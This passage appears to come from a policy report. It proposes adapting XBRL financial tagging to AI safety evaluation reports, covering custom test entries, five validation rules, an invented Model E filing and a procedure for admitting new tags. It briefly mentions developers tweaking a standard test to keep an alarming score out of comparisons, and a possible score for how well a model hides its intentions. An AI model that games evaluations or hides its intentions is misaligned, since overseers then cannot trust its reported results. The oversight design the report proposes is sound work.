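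The European Union's remedy for custom tags is called anchoring. A company must link each custom tag in its main financial statements, apart from subtotals, to the closest standard tag with a broader meaning. CloudPlanRevenue would link to revenue, so software could at least identify what kind of number it was. If a custom tag combines several standard tags, the company links it to each one. XBRL International's *SEC analyse extension use* explains that algorithms can then follow the connections between standard tags and a company's own. A company could still make the link useless by choosing a tag as broad as "assets".

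Automated checks can't detect a number that is plausible but wrong. If a company entered $13 million instead of $12 million everywhere, the totals might still add up. An auditor could catch this by comparing the tags with the accounts. European auditors generally give an opinion on the tagging, but the SEC doesn't require one.

When many companies invent the same tag, the best remedy is to add it to the taxonomy. XBRL International's *Custom tags decline* (2025) suggests that the taxonomy still lacks tags needed by the largest companies, whose rate of custom tags didn't fall in 2024. But companies don't always use a tag once it's added. FASB added one for the yearly write-down of leased assets in 2020, and in October 2021 SEC staff were still telling companies to stop using their own tags for it. Three months later, XBRL US approved a check, listed in its *Approved Validation Rules*, that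 flags these custom tags.

### Custom tags for AI tests

AI developers would need custom tags more often than companies do in financial filings, because they keep inventing new tests and finding new capabilities. The sample AI taxonomy reduces this need by storing the name of the test as a dimension. A developer with a new test would need a custom entry only for the name, and could use the standard tags for completions, trials, safeguards and everything else.

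If a developer added active defenders to the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step cyber range, a custom entry would be justified because the standard list has no such test. The developer would anchor the entry to the original range and describe the change. Readers could then find both tests in one search, but they couldn't compare the scores directly, because 2 completions out of 10 against defenders may show more skill than 3 out of 10 without them. Subscription revenue, by contrast, can be compared directly with total revenue because it is part of that total.

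A developer could also change one trivial step in a standard test to keep an alarming score out of comparisons. An AI board could discourage this by requiring any developer that modifies a standard test to also report its score on the original version.

### Five validation rules and an invented filing

The five rules below assume that the taxonomy also has a test date and an optional success rate, which developers enter as a percentage from 0 to 100:

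| Rule | Check | If a result fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Counts | Trials is a whole number of at least 1. Completions is a whole number from 0 to the number of trials. | Reject |
| 2. Rate | The success rate equals 100 × completions ÷ trials, to within half a percentage point. | Reject |
| 3. Conditions | Every dimension has a value. "Not reported" counts as a value if the developer gives a reason. | Reject |
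| 4. Date | The test took place after the developer finished this model version and before it filed the report. | Warn |
| 5. Custom entries | Each custom entry has a definition and an anchor, and its name doesn't match a standard entry. | Warn |

Suppose a developer finishes Model E on February 1, 2027, and files these two results on March 1:

| Entry | Result 1 | Result 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | 32-step range | 32-step range with defenders (custom, defined and anchored) |
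| Model version | E-1 | E-1 |
| Evaluator | Developer | Developer |
| Test date | February 12 | February 20 |
| Safeguards | Off | *Empty* |
| Test harness | H1 | H1 |
| Attempts per trial | 1 | 1 |
| Completions | 6 | 2 |
| Trials | 20 | 10 |
| Success rate (%) | 0.3 | 20 |

Result 1 fails rule 2. Six completions in 20 trials is 30%, but the developer entered 0.3, which software would read as 0.3%. A check that the rate lies between 0 and 100 would have missed this error, because a weak model could score 0.3%. American accounting tags instead store 30% as 0.30, so one of XBRL US's checks flags percentages entered as more than 10, which would mean more than 1,000%. Either convention works if the taxonomy states it and a rule tests it.

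Result 2 fails rule 3 because the safeguards field is empty. Both results pass the other rules.

If the system had accepted the filing, a hospital searching for models that complete the range at least a quarter of the time would have missed Model E. The system should reject only the faulty results and publish the rest of the report at once, with a notice that two results need correction. Suspending the whole report would keep safety information from the public because of a typing error.

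Rules 4 and 5 produce only warnings, because honest filings can break them. A developer might test an early version of a model and reasonably believe that the result still applies, or give a new test a name that resembles an old one. XBRL US recommends using a check for a year before the SEC adopts it, so that unusual cases come to light. An AI board could likewise run all five rules as warnings for the first few months.

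None of the rules would detect the error if the developer had entered "off" when the safeguards were on, or one attempt when the model had four. To find such errors, someone has to compare the entries with the test logs. If developers filed 2,880 results a year, as in the earlier estimate, an outside auditor could check a random 5% of them, or 144. The auditor should choose the sample after the developer has filed, so that the developer can't prepare only the sampled entries carefully.

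### Admitting new tags

An AI board could use the following procedure for new test names:

1. A developer or evaluator creates a custom entry with a definition, an anchor and a sentence on why no standard entry fits. It can use the entry immediately.
2. Within ten working days, the board's staff check whether a suitable entry already exists. If it does, the developer refiles the result under that entry.
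3. Once two organizations have used the same test, the staff propose a standard entry and take comments for 15 days.
4. The board votes on the proposals every three months and publishes a new version of the taxonomy.
5. The staff link the old custom entries to the new standard one, so that a single search finds earlier and later results.
6. From the next version on, the filing system warns anyone who still uses the custom entry.

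FASB updates its taxonomy once a year, which would be too slow for AI safety reports when the leading model changes every two months. XBRL US's *Approximate Public Exposure Periods for DQC Rules and Guidance* shows that the group opens new checks for public comment three times a year, so quarterly updates seem manageable for a much smaller AI safety taxonomy.

The short comment period applies only to test names. A new element that measures a danger, such as a score for how well a model hides its intentions, should go through the full procedure. Developers could report it under a custom tag in the meantime.

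Some tests would never reach the third step because a developer keeps them secret and nobody else can run them. Their entries should stay custom, with a label showing that only one organization has used them. The board should also retire standard tests that no longer separate strong models from weak ones, but keep their entries searchable, because readers need the older results to see how quickly models have improved.
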